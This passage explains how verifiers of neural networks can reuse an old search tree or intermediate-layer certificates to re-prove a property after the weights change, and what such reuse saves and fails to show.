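After a small change to the weights, a verifier can begin at the leaves of the old search tree. This is sound because a neuron's input is either positive or not, whatever the weights are, so the leaves still cover every input. The verifier has to prove each leaf again for the new network, but it can skip the failed attempts above the leaves. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 failed attempts, so the verifier makes 1,000 attempts instead of 1,999. If every attempt takes equally long, this can at most halve the time. A larger speedup requires something else, such as using the old tree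 to choose better splits.

Reusing the old tree saves less work as the differences between the networks grow. Some old leaves may no longer be provable, so the verifier has to split them further. If the new network is easier to verify, starting at the root might take only a few steps, while reusing the old tree means checking all 1,000 leaves. If retraining changes the roles of the neurons, the old splits still cover all inputs but probably no longer help.

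A verifier can also save a certificate, which records a fact about the middle of the network. Suppose the old proof has two parts. The first shows that, for a certain region of inputs, every neuron in the third layer outputs a value between 0 and 2. The second shows that the later layers give a safe output whenever all these values lie between 0 and 2.5. If engineers change only the first three layers, the second part remains valid, and the verifier only has to show that the new values stay in that range. The proof still holds if a neuron now reaches 2.3. If one reaches 2.6, the certificate no longer applies, although the network may still be safe.

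The same certificate can be reused for other input regions of the old network, as long as their third-layer values stay below 2.5. If engineers retrain only the last layers, the first part of the proof remains valid and the verifier has to redo only the second. If every weight changes, the verifier has to check both parts again, although the old limits may still be a useful guess.

Such a proof shows that a chosen property of the old network also holds for the new one, without comparing the two networks' outputs. If the property is that a collision-avoidance network never advises a left turn in a certain situation, both versions may satisfy it while one advises a right turn and the other advises no turn.
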